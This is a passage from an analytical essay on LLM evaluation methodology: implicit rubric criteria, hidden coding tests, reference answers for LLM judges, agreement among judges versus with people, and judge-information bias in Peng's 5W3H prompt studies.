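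Fairness also depends on what the evaluator is comparing. If two models receive the same short prompt, the evaluator learns little about either by testing for private requirements, since both have to guess. If the evaluator is comparing the short prompt with a long one, the private requirements are most of what the long prompt adds. The guide written from the short prompt should then lose points for missing them, but the evaluator should blame the prompt, not the model, for the loss.

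### Explicit and implicit criteria in rubric benchmarks

ResearchRubrics has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria. One expert drafts each prompt and its criteria, a second reviews them, and a third makes final changes. These experts have a strong background in science or technology and are good at designing tasks, but they aren't necessarily specialists in a prompt's subject.

Each criterion belongs to one of six categories, the largest of which are explicit and implicit requirements. An implicit requirement is something a well-informed person would expect without asking for it, such as the side effects or cost of a medical treatment. By this definition, every implicit requirement should be inferable from the prompt.

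The best agent, Gemini Deep Research, scored 67.7%. Sharma and colleagues report that implicit requirements and synthesis (connecting information from several sources) together account for 45–50% of failures. A later passage gives the same figure for implicit requirements alone.

Either way, the figure doesn't show that agents find implicit requirements harder. It is a share of all failures, so it depends on how many criteria are implicit. If 12 of a rubric's 24 criteria were implicit and an agent failed a third of each kind, half of its failures would be on implicit criteria even though it did equally well on both kinds.

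Criteria weighted 4 or 5 out of 5, whether as rewards or penalties, are mandatory, and the rest are optional. Most failures on implicit requirements involved optional criteria, while failures on explicit requirements came mainly from mandatory ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that agents usually meet basic unstated expectations but miss the finer ones. A low weight is also a sensible compromise when an evaluator isn't sure that an unstated requirement can be inferred.

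*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) labels each of its 4,014 criteria as explicit or implicit, where implicit means "reasonably implied by the task". The best of twelve agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4% overall. The paper gives scores by subject area but not separately for explicit and implicit criteria.

In one LifeSearch task, a user wants to compare tuition and admissions figures for two American universities, including the middle range of SAT scores and its midpoint. One implicit criterion, marked as a must-have, requires the answer to calculate the midpoint as the average of the 25th and 75th percentiles and to state that rule. The calculation follows from the word "midpoint". The need to state the rule is less obvious, and an answer that gave the right number without the rule would fail. Another implicit criterion, a table with one row per school, is marked as only nice to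 have. That seems right, since the user asked for aligned figures and a table is one way to align them.

The LifeSearch judge receives these labels, but it decides only whether the report meets the criterion. Its instructions don't include checking whether the criterion was a reasonable inference, so any mistake in the label carries over into the score.

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria. Each rubric had to cover every aspect of a perfect answer, which invites requirements that the prompt did not state. The benchmark groups criteria by subject, such as legal accuracy or handling uncertainty. To find bad criteria, a second expert reviews and edits each task, and an independent expert later marks every criterion as valid or not. The experts agreed on validity 93.9% of the time.

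That is good evidence that the criteria make sense to people in the profession. It is weaker evidence that they can be inferred from the prompt, because a reviewer may accept a criterion as sound advice without asking whether the prompt implied it. An expert would also have trouble noticing an assumption that everyone in their field makes.

All three benchmarks also shape their prompts. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, because a correct answer in one state may be wrong in another. LifeSearch excludes requests that lack essential information, and its experts rewrite the rest to be self-contained. Stating the private requirements is fair to the models but removes the kind of prompt that causes the dispute. ResearchRubrics keeps more of these prompts, with 17 of its 101 leaving at least three key factors open. Those 17 are also the longest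 on average, at 130 words against 76 for the fully specified ones, so a long prompt isn't necessarily complete.

### When a criterion assumes too much

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, identify nine kinds of rubric defect, based on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some from ResearchRubrics. Two of these defects support the complaint about unfairness. A rubric is "misaligned" if it grades the wrong thing or assumes context that isn't in the prompt, such as an audience or a jurisdiction. It is "rigid" if it makes narrow demands that the prompt neither states nor reasonably implies. But they also count it as a defect to leave out a requirement that the prompt implies, so they don't want rubrics to cover only what the prompt literally says.

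Under these rules, a criterion requiring spring advice is a defect when the prompt says only "write a 5-day Tokyo travel guide", even though the blogger wants it. The rules compare the rubric only with the prompt, so they treat a requirement the blogger left unstated the same as an arbitrary one.

One of the measures in the paper has the same limitation. The content validity ratio, which comes from educational and workplace testing, counts how many members of an expert panel consider a criterion essential:

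CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

where *N* is the size of the panel and *n* the number who say "essential". It runs from −1 to 1. Aich and colleagues used five imaginary experts, which GPT-5.5 created from the task instruction alone. Suppose such a panel considered the Tokyo prompt. All five might call open attractions essential, for a ratio of 1. One might say the same of spring advice, and one of starting in Asakusa, and both would get (1 − 2.5) / 2.5 = −0.6. The blogger needs the first of these two and has no interest in the second.

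The measure does respond to bad criteria. When half of a rubric's criteria became misaligned, the average ratio fell by 0.65 on one set of tasks and 0.45 on another. Asking a language model to find the defect worked less well. Claude Opus 4.8 looked at 480 rubrics with a planted defect and 60 without, and had to name the defect or say there was none. It found every misaligned rubric, but only a third of the rubrics it called misaligned were. It recognized only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. An evaluator who asks a model to look for unwarranted assumptions should expect many false alarms.

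*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rubrics automatically and limits the unstated requirements they can include. In one step, a model lists what the prompt asks for and adds any missing criteria. For each criterion it adds, the model must quote the user's words that support it. It may not add expectations based only on common sense.

This strict rule covers only that step. In other steps, a language model acts as a domain expert, reads an answer and lists what a careful expert would have included. It is told not to raise situations the user never described. Under a further rule, any specific facts a criterion requires, such as names or numbers, must appear in the prompt, follow from it by ordinary reasoning, or be common knowledge. Otherwise, as Tkachenko and colleagues point out, a model can pass only by inventing the facts, and it fails if it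 acknowledges that they are missing. A criterion requiring the family's hotel address in the Tokyo guide would have this effect.

Two medical examples in the paper show why such limits are useful. For each, Tkachenko and colleagues compared how the automatic rubric and a rubric written by physicians ranked the same answers:

| Correlation with the physicians' ranking | Severe allergic reaction | Anaesthetic in a Nigerian village |
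|---|---|---|
| First rubric | 0.613 | 0.632 |
| After adding criteria | 0.420 | 0.531 |
| After removing poor criteria | 0.925 | 0.682 |

In both cases, the added criteria at first made the rubric worse. One criterion, which the physicians hadn't asked for, penalized answers for stating with certainty that the reaction was anaphylaxis. But the final rubrics beat the originals, so some unstated expectations were worth adding. Two examples selected for the paper can't show how often this happens.

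### Hidden tests as the standard for coding tasks

Coding benchmarks illustrate the dispute. The agent receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code. The change counts as correct if it passes tests that the agent hasn't seen. In SWE-bench Pro, which uses real GitHub issues, some tests fail before the change and must pass after it. Others already pass and must still pass, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything.

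Suppose a user files an issue asking that a program also export its data with semicolons instead of commas. A programmer would infer that the old comma exports must keep working. If the company's accounting software needs empty fields to read "NA", that is a private requirement. If a test calls the new function by a name that isn't in the issue, the requirement is arbitrary, and a good solution fails because its author chose another name. Unlike such a test, a judge reading a travel guide can accept a clear list in place of a table.

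One partial check is whether any agent passes the tests from the description alone. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, did something close to this when selecting tasks for an experiment. From the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, they kept the 417 with at least three tests that had to start passing, then narrowed these to 100 that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts.

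The tests for those 100 probably don't require anything unknowable, unless the models saw the original fix in training. The pass rates are much less informative about the other 317, where the tasks may be too hard or the tests may be unfair. To find out, someone has to compare each failed test with the description and judge whether a good programmer could have known what the test requires.

### Removing information on purpose

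With an ordinary vague request, nobody can be sure what is missing. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues start with a complete request and remove part of it, so they know exactly what the agent wasn't told. A language model first divides the request into pieces of information. It rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and for guessability (whether an agent could work it out from the rest). The most useful pieces to remove have a high priority:

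priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

For a full version of the Tokyo request, the season might get a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, for a priority of 1. The readers' never having been to Japan might also get a criticality of 1, but a guessability of 0.5, because most people who need such a guide are new to the country. Its priority would then be 0.5.

These ratings are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues then have agents attempt the shortened request several times and sort it by the results:

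| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt fails |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeed, and they end in different ways |
| Benign | Every attempt succeeds in the same way |
| New task | Every attempt ends the same way, fails the original standard, and does what the shortened request says |

This lets evaluators test whether a requirement can be inferred, rather than argue about it. The agents managed without the missing information in a benign case but couldn't recover it in an outcome-critical one.

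The "new task" category is the most direct answer to the complaint about unfairness. If the original request was for all users aged 18 to 34 and the shortened one is for all users, an agent that returns everyone has done what it was asked. Pu and colleagues discard such cases. The short Tokyo prompt is similar, because a good guide for autumn visitors is a complete answer to it.

Of 233 shortened requests for tasks set in a simulated software company, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The low number of benign cases doesn't mean that agents infer little in general, since the system tends to remove details that are important and hard to guess. Agents rarely finish these tasks even with full instructions, so some failures probably have causes other than the missing details. The categories also depend on what particular agents can infer, which may be less than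 a competent person could.

Pu and colleagues also gave agents a way to ask questions. A language model plays the user and knows what was removed. It answers questions about that and tells the agent to use its best judgment on everything else. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed at least once in three attempts, on a benchmark of tool use called MCP-Atlas:

| Agent | Full request | One piece removed | One removed, can ask | Two removed | Two removed, can ask |
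|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

The drops are partly due to how the tasks were selected. The first three agents had already solved all of the tasks in full, and half of the shortened versions were included because agents always failed them. The gains from asking are more informative. Every agent did better when it could ask, by 11 to 42 percentage points, so many of their failures came from lacking information they could have used. No agent got back to its score on the full request, even though the answers were available.

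### Credit for asking

An evaluator can also leave the prompt vague, show the intent only to the judge, and tell the judge to credit responses that ask for missing information. The parents' August trip is then no longer an unfair test of guessing. A model that asks when they are travelling has identified what is missing, and the judge, who knows the trip is in August, can see that the question matters. RubricBench's human-written criteria did this for the savings request by requiring a good answer to ask for the interest rate.

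Credit for asking questions needs limits, or a model could earn it by asking about everything. A question should count only if the answer would change the guide. For the Tokyo prompt, questions about the season or children would count, but asking for the blog's name wouldn't. Pu and colleagues divide the improvement in an agent's results by the number of questions it asked, so unnecessary questions lower the figure. They found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few.

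Whether a model should ask a clarifying question depends on how much the answer would improve its output. Under the invented scores used earlier for three kinds of traveller, the short guide averaged 6.75 out of 10. A model that asked who was travelling and then wrote a guide that scored 9 for that person would gain 2.25 points, minus a deduction for interrupting the user. If the model stops after asking and the user doesn't reply, the user gets no guide.

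In LifeSearch, the agents GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes asked a question partway through a task. The test has no user to reply, so the run could end without a report. Giving the agents credit for a good question would be generous, because they broke an instruction in their prompt to complete the task and never ask for human help.

The case is harder without such an instruction, because the model can't tell whether anyone will reply, and in an ordinary chat somebody usually would. Failing it for asking a question punishes it for not knowing how the test works, just as failing it over a word limit it was never given would. But if a question alone scored as well as a finished guide, models could avoid the work whenever a prompt was vague, and nearly every short prompt is vague about something.

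A model can avoid the problem by answering the question and then asking about the intent. In Rubricon's anaesthetic example, a person in rural Nigeria asks whether lidocaine is available in their village. GPT-5.2 answered in full, explained when the person might need to travel, and then asked what they wanted the drug for. Its answer scored 0.705 on the physicians' rubric, against 0.410 for an answer from Gemini 3 Flash that ended without a question. The GPT-5.2 answer was also better in other ways, so the question explains only part of the difference.

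For the Tokyo prompt, the equivalent is to write a guide for adults visiting in spring, state that assumption, and offer to adapt the guide for children or another season. The blogger can use it straight away, and the parents can see that it isn't for them. If nobody can reply, a judge can fairly give credit for the stated assumption and the offer, provided the response also includes the guide. If somebody can reply, the evaluator should let the conversation continue and score the resulting guide, deducting for questions that didn't change it. In either case, the evaluator should tell the model beforehand whether anyone will answer.

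## Whether a reference helps or misleads the judge

Even a fair standard is useful only if it improves the judge's verdicts. Suppose the blogger approves a Tokyo guide as a reference answer, and the evaluator shows it to the judge along with two new guides. The judge now has more information about what the blogger wants, so it may choose better. But it may also mark down a good guide for including a garden that the reference leaves out.

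Researchers test this by having the same judge evaluate the same outputs with and without extra information and comparing its verdicts with people's. Whether the information helps depends largely on what the judge has to decide.

### Questions the judge can't answer itself

The strongest evidence for references comes from questions with one right answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions and a reference answer for each. In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April, pays $21,000 in total, and needs to know the expense for the nine months to December. The answer is $7,875, and a response with any other figure is wrong even if it is well written.

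Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark and collected 1,200 answers in all from six models. Three people graded each answer, and the analysis excluded the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table shows how well three of these judges agreed with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance).

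| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Human references helped in every row of the results table, and they helped far more on questions the judge had itself answered wrong. On those questions, Phi 4 judged no better than chance without a reference. GPT-4o judged worse when given its own wrong answer as a reference than when given no reference.

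A reference also has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the human references to make them wrong while keeping their style. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall agreement with the graders was 0.69 with the correct human reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong one. Agreement was 0.61 when the references were answers GPT-4o had written and people had confirmed as correct, so correctness seems to matter more than who wrote the reference. Evaluators can't assume a reference is correct. Of the 40 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, all written by GPT-4, 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

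A reference Tokyo guide can be wrong for the person who asked, even though no guide is correct in the way that $7,875 is. For example, an excellent guide for the blogger would be a bad reference if the parents had asked. The finance questions don't test for this problem because they were written to be unambiguous.

### Choosing the better of two open-ended answers

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested references on a wider range of requests, many of which allow several good answers. Eleven open models judged pairs of outputs from five datasets in which people had already chosen the better one. GPT-4o, which was more capable than any of the judges, wrote the references. The judges saw each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second output.

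Shi and colleagues compared their own prompts for the judge with prompts from two earlier benchmarks, LLMBar and HREF. The figures are the average share of pairs in which the judge chose the output that people had preferred:

| Judge's prompt | No reference | With GPT-4o's reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 6.8 percentage points (from 72.3% to 79.1%) includes the effect of a better prompt. Comparing the two prompts that Shi and colleagues wrote themselves is fairer and gives a gain of 5.4 points. Adding a reference to the older prompts gained only about two points.

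The older prompts included little guidance on how to use the reference. The new one instructs the judge to check facts against it, compare how closely each output matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. The last instruction would be risky for a travel guide, because a useful paragraph on rainy days would count against the guide if the reference had none.

Weaker judges gained the most from references. Compared with the same team's prompt without a reference, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 71.8% to 79.4%, while Llama-3.1-70B barely changed, from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen-2.5-14B fell slightly. A reference may therefore do little to help a strong judge if it was written by a model of similar ability. Shi and colleagues found that human-edited references helped the strongest judges they tested, but only on one dataset of deliberately misleading pairs.

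References also increased how often two judges chose the same output, from 76.6% to 81.4% on average. Some of this increase probably comes from judges being right more often, since accuracy rose as well.

GPT-4o wrote its references from the request, so when the request was underspecified, it had to infer the intent. A judge that uses such a reference still relies on an inferred intent, but one inferred by a stronger model.

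### A reference summary beside the article

The case against references comes from a task where the judge has to find mistakes. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) uses FRANK, a collection of news summaries in which people have labelled each sentence as accurate or not. FRANK also includes a human-written reference summary for each article. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed 310 machine-written summaries totalling 632 sentences, about half of which contained errors. It reviewed them four times and was given different material each time.

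| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

(The 95% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really are faulty. Balanced accuracy also takes account of the sentences the judge leaves alone:

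balanced accuracy = (share of faulty sentences flagged + share of correct sentences not flagged) / 2

A judge that flagged everything would catch every error but clear nothing, so it would score (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as random guessing. The judge scored close to that without the article, and (0.84 + 0.69) / 2, or about 0.77, with it.

Giving the judge the article raised its precision by 0.195, but adding the reference summary then lowered it by 0.160. Precision fell because the judge flagged more than twice as many correct sentences with the reference, even though it also caught more of the errors (93% instead of 84%).

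Kumar and colleagues say this happens because two accurate summaries of an article can include different facts. If an article gives both the cost of a new bridge and its opening date, but the reference summary mentions only the cost, a judge that checks against the reference will flag a sentence about the date, even though the article is available and confirms it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they present this as an interpretation.

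The reference did help on questions with a single correct answer. Kumar and colleagues had the same judge review 500 pairs of correct and false answers from another dataset, HaluEval. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the answer under review, 0.852 when it also saw the relevant background text, and 0.919 when it saw the reference answer instead of the background text. Adding the reference to the background text raised accuracy by 0.051. Part of the reference's advantage arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, which makes it easy to recognise. The share of false answers caught is a fairer comparison, and was 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the background text.

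On the same dataset, the judge scored 0.790 when it saw only the answer and 0.645 when it also saw the question. With the question, it flagged 54% of correct answers, up from 20%. Kumar and colleagues think the question prompted the judge to form its own answer and use that as a reference, but they can't be sure because the two prompts also differed in wording. If they are right, a judge given no reference may still be using one of its own, and the results for GPT-4o's own wrong answers show that this can badly mislead it.

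*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* has three authors, all of whom work for a company, Hosho. They wrote down 83 specific predictions before the relevant runs, but the predictions were private and outsiders couldn't check them when the paper was published. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the bar they had set. Both predictions about the reference summaries were among the 32, but Kumar and colleagues had already seen some of the related results when they wrote those two. The HaluEval comparison with references was exploratory.

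The result for summaries held up in repeated runs, but it comes from only one judge and one collection. It also depends on a second language model, which decided whether each of the judge's complaints matched a labelled error, and nobody checked those decisions by hand.

### Three different jobs

These results are compatible because the judges had different tasks. When a question has one correct answer, the reference contains nearly everything the judge needs, and an answer that conflicts with it is wrong.

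When the judge chooses the better of two outputs, it compares both with the same reference. Suppose the reference is a guide to Tokyo that starts in Asakusa, and both outputs are guides that start in Shinjuku. The judge may mark both down for this, but the penalty cancels out, and the choice depends on other differences. The judge can be far too harsh on both guides and still pick the right one, so its accuracy at choosing is a poor measure of how many false complaints it would make.

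A reference answer makes it harder for the judge to find unsupported sentences. Anything the reference omits can look like a mistake, and because the judge decides on each sentence separately, its errors don't cancel out.

The difference seems more likely to come from judges treating absence from the reference as a fault than from the type of text or simply from seeing one output at a time. Shi and colleagues report that references raised judges' accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5% on summaries, one of their five datasets, and also helped judges who scored outputs singly. However, this explanation draws on studies with different judges, prompts and data, and none of them gave the same judge all three jobs.

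Choosing between two outputs also has a weakness, because the penalties for departing from the reference cancel only if both guides depart from it equally. If one guide starts in Asakusa, like the reference, and the other has the better cost table, a judge looking for resemblance could pick the first. Shi and colleagues tried asking the judge only which output was more similar to the reference, and this prompt scored 77.7%, 1.4 points below their best. So resemblance was a good sign of quality on their data, but it may be a worse one for a long travel guide, which contains more incidental choices.

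### A finished answer or a description of what is wanted

A reference document should be less prone to this problem, because it can list which features of a guide are incidental. The judge then has a reason to accept a guide that looks nothing like the one the blogger had in mind.

A reference answer may not meet all the requirements. For *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models design language lessons and materials, experts prepared both the criteria and a reference answer for each task. Teachers and other practitioners then marked some of the reference answers against the criteria and passed them only 80.9% of the time, where Edgell and colleagues had expected nearly 100%. They attribute the gap to real ambiguity in judging teaching, although some of the reference answers may have failed to meet the criteria. Either way, a judge who inferred the requirements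 from the reference answers would get some of the requirements wrong. *L2-Bench* avoids this by giving the judge each criterion together with the reference answer.

Kumar and colleagues found some evidence that stating requirements reduces false complaints. They had a judge assess 166 answers written from retrieved passages, and varied whether it saw the question, the passages and a list of requirements defining what counted as a defect. To measure what each item contributed, they averaged its effect over every order in which the three could be added (its Shapley value). The passages accounted for the whole increase in the share of errors found, about 32 percentage points. The requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. But only 33 of the answers were error-free, and they turned to this analysis after a broader one did not show the result they had predicted.

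In another experiment, the judge had to decide whether a response satisfied every constraint in its instructions, rather than whether it was good. The judge had the instructions in both cases. The share of satisfied constraints that it wrongly reported as broken fell from 55.3% to 40.5%. However, when the models that wrote the responses revised them using the judge's reports, the more precise question did not improve the results.

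These requirements defined errors, not what a particular person wanted. The human-written criteria in RubricBench are closer to a reference document, and judges chose better with them than with their own criteria. But none of these studies gave the same judges a reference answer and a reference document for the same outputs. It is reasonable to expect that the document would mislead them less, but this is still untested.

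An evaluator might want to supply both, with the finished guide as an illustration. But with the news summaries, the reference undid most of the benefit even though the judge had the right source. Telling the judge that the guide is only one acceptable example might prevent a similar loss, and this would be easy to test.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Without human verdicts to check against, an evaluator may treat agreement between judges as a sign that a standard is good. If five judges disagree about a guide, the standard may be unclear, and rewriting the standard until they agree can seem to improve it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether this kind of rewriting does improve the standard.

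They split the existing instructions for human annotators in three datasets into 75 separate criteria. Five judges, three of them Claude models, applied the criteria to a practice set. An editor model, also a Claude, then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. It used the disputed examples and the judges' reasons, but no human ratings. For example, if a rubric requires a Tokyo guide to "suit beginners", some judges might look for an explanation of the trains and others for famous sights. The editor might then rewrite the criterion to require an explanation of the trains.

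Other researchers had already found that adding examples or context to any part of a rubric can raise agreement. As a control, Han and Kim therefore had the same editor rewrite an equal number of criteria chosen at random from those not selected. The judges then scored new outputs under each version.

The table shows how the targeted rewriting changed agreement. Agreement among judges is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. The measure of agreement with people differs by dataset, so the figures in the last column aren't comparable across datasets.

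| Dataset | Among judges, against the original | Among judges, against the control | With people, against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR Topical-Chat (dialogue) | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Han and Kim decided beforehand to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero. Only the two SummEval figures qualify. Alpha on SummEval rose from 0.577 to 0.646, and the control shows that the rise came from choosing the disputed criteria. Agreement with the experts' ratings did not detectably change. The 95% interval for that change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or a somewhat larger loss is possible, and Han and Kim did not test whether the two versions were equivalent.

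On all three datasets, judges agreed slightly less with people after the targeted rewriting than after the random rewriting. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that resolving disputes brings judges closer to people.

The other two datasets are weaker tests. On HealthBench, the editor rewrote only 5 of 34 criteria, which applied to 15% of the items. The editor was also a Claude model, so it may have favoured readings that the three Claude judges shared.

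Han and Kim explain that disagreement shows where a criterion has several readings, but not which one the annotators had in mind. If they took "suit beginners" to be about famous sights, rewriting it to require an explanation of the trains makes five judges agree on the wrong thing. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using the original instructions or a small set of human ratings to decide what those criteria should mean. For the Tokyo guide, the evaluator could ask the blogger.

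Agreement between judges is only loosely connected to their accuracy. Suppose two judges each choose between the guides in 100 pairs, and each is right 80 times. They agree on all 100 pairs if they make the same 20 mistakes, but on only 60 if their mistakes never coincide. Two worse judges, each right 60 times, could also agree on all 100 if they shared every mistake. Language models share many mistakes, so a rise in agreement can come from better judgments or from more shared mistakes.

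In the study by Shi and colleagues, agreement and accuracy rose together, but accuracy could be measured only because people had already chosen the better output in each pair. Agreement alone can show only that judges apply a standard more consistently, not that the standard is better. This limit applies to the agreement gains from adding context in *Contextualized Evaluations* and to any rubric that researchers recommend because several models give the same scores with it. To show that a new standard is better, a study has to compare the judges' verdicts with human ones under both the old standard and the new. If it credits a particular change to the standard, it also needs a control like Han and Kim's.

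Agreement with people can also mislead if a study measures it in different ways. In *L2-Bench*, the automated judge's agreement with the practitioners' majority vote was 0.746 (Cohen's kappa), while the practitioners' agreement with one another was 0.362 (Krippendorff's alpha). Edgell and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than the practitioners. A majority vote is also easier to agree with because it removes much of the variation between individuals.

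It also matters who the human raters are. The experts who rated the SummEval summaries hadn't asked for them. To support a claim that a new standard better reflects an unstated intent, a study most needs verdicts from the people who had that intent.

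## How a detailed prompt can score differently because the judge knows more

An evaluator may compare a short prompt with a detailed one by showing the judge each output with only the prompt that produced it. The detailed prompt then affects both what the tested model writes and what the judge looks for, so the judge holds the two outputs to different standards.

Suppose the short Tokyo prompt and Peng's full description produced exactly the same 1,600-word guide, with no cost table. A judge given only the short prompt would find nothing wrong with it, but one given the full description would find it too long and mark it down for the missing table.

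The bias can also favour the detailed prompt. A guide that spends a paragraph on buying a transit card may look padded to a judge who has only the short prompt, but a judge who knows that the readers have never been to Japan sees that they need it.

In Wen and colleagues' notation for answers (a) and scores (S), with *q* as the complete request and *q′* as the vaguer one, a study that judges each answer against its own prompt reports

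S(a(q); q) − S(a(q′); q′)

which is the sum of two differences:

[S(a(q); q) − S(a(q′); q)] + [S(a(q′); q) − S(a(q′); q′)]

The first bracket compares two answers under one standard, so it measures the gain in conveyance. The second scores a single answer twice, so it reflects only the judge's information. With invented scores out of 5, the two can combine like this:

| | Judge finds more missing | Judge recognises more |
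|---|---|---|
| Short prompt's guide, judged with the short prompt | 5 | 3 |
| Short prompt's guide, judged with the full description | 3 | 4 |
| Detailed prompt's guide, judged with the full description | 4 | 4 |
| Difference the study reports | −1 | +1 |
| Difference under one standard | +1 | 0 |

The detailed prompt is better but appears worse in the first case, and it appears better but makes no difference in the second. The study never collects the scores in the middle row, so readers can't tell which case applies.

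### The 5W3H experiment

The second of Peng's 5W3H studies, the source of the Tokyo example, has this design. Each of its 60 tasks comes in four versions. The short prompt is a one-sentence request. The raw prompt answers the eight questions in JSON, a data format meant for programs. The detailed prompt puts those answers in ordinary language under headings such as "Purpose (Why)". For Tokyo, the answers specify the order of the guide, from an overview to closing tips, and an enthusiastic tone. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the expanded prompt from the short request alone, making up the other seven answers. That prompt is about 1,000 words long and has the same layout as the detailed one.

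The tasks were 20 travel guides, 20 market analyses, and 20 technical explanations or research plans, each in Chinese, English and Japanese. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Kimi answered every version, for 60 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 2,160 outputs. DeepSeek-V3 then scored them all for goal alignment. It also gave five other ratings, which Peng averaged into a composite score. Each figure below is an average over 180 outputs:

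| | Short | Raw JSON | Detailed | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal alignment, Chinese | 4.344 | 4.094 | 4.606 | 4.494 |
| Goal alignment, English | 4.489 | 2.450 | 4.228 | 4.233 |
| Goal alignment, Japanese | 4.639 | 3.394 | 4.439 | 4.389 |
| Composite, Chinese | 4.838 | 4.000 | 4.527 | 4.324 |
| Composite, English | 4.126 | 2.322 | 2.899 | 3.482 |
| Composite, Japanese | 4.699 | 3.169 | 4.170 | 4.071 |

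On goal alignment, the detailed prompt scored 0.26 points higher than the short one in Chinese, but 0.26 lower in English and 0.20 lower in Japanese. All three differences are statistically significant, but the judge did not score the outputs by the same standard, because it had to infer the intent behind the short prompts but not the detailed ones.

The first study, which covered only Chinese, used the same procedure. Its instructions to the judge included the prompt itself and gave separate rules for simple and structured prompts, so the judge had to work out which kind it had. Peng nevertheless describes the judge as blind to condition because the instructions never named the condition.

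On Chinese travel tasks, short prompts scored 4.800 and detailed ones 4.533, which Peng explains by the judge holding outputs to the added details. The judge's knowledge of added details should also affect scores on Chinese business tasks, where detailed prompts won by 4.500 to 3.817. There, Peng credits the prompt with narrowing down what the user wanted. That may be right, but the scores could look the same if the judge were rewarding outputs for matching details it recognised. The business result also did not carry over to English, where short prompts scored 3.883 and detailed ones 3.733.

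The detailed prompts certainly conveyed some of the user's intent to the model. One prompt in the first study asked for a psychological training experiment for 25 people at an emergency command centre, on a budget of ¥80,000, and the output included a breakdown of the budget. No model could have guessed that figure. But the averages can't show how much of any difference in scores comes from successes like this one.

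### Dual inflation

Peng argues that short prompts benefit from a "dual inflation", meaning that their scores are undeservedly high and also undeservedly uniform across models.

The first half of the argument is based on a real flaw in the composite score. One of its five ratings is adherence to constraints, and an output can't violate constraints if the prompt has none. In the first study, all 180 outputs from short prompts got a 5 on this rating, while those from detailed prompts averaged 4.467. Peng says that leaving it out reduces the gap in composite scores "substantially", but the published averages show a modest reduction, from 0.31 points to about 0.26.

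The remaining gap could still be inflation, since detailed prompts set a larger task and also scored lower on task completion, 4.644 against 4.983. The detailed prompts may also have led to worse writing. Peng suggests that judges may like the shorter, more polished outputs that simple prompts produce. Nobody measured what the same output would have scored under the standard applied to the outputs it was compared with, so we can't tell whether its score was inflated.

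In the English travel tasks, short prompts averaged 4.983 on goal alignment, so the judge gave 59 of the 60 guides a 5 and the other a 4. Peng cites these tasks as a case of inflated composite scores, but their composite average was only 3.293. If either score is inflated, it is more likely goal alignment, the measure Peng recommends as the corrective.

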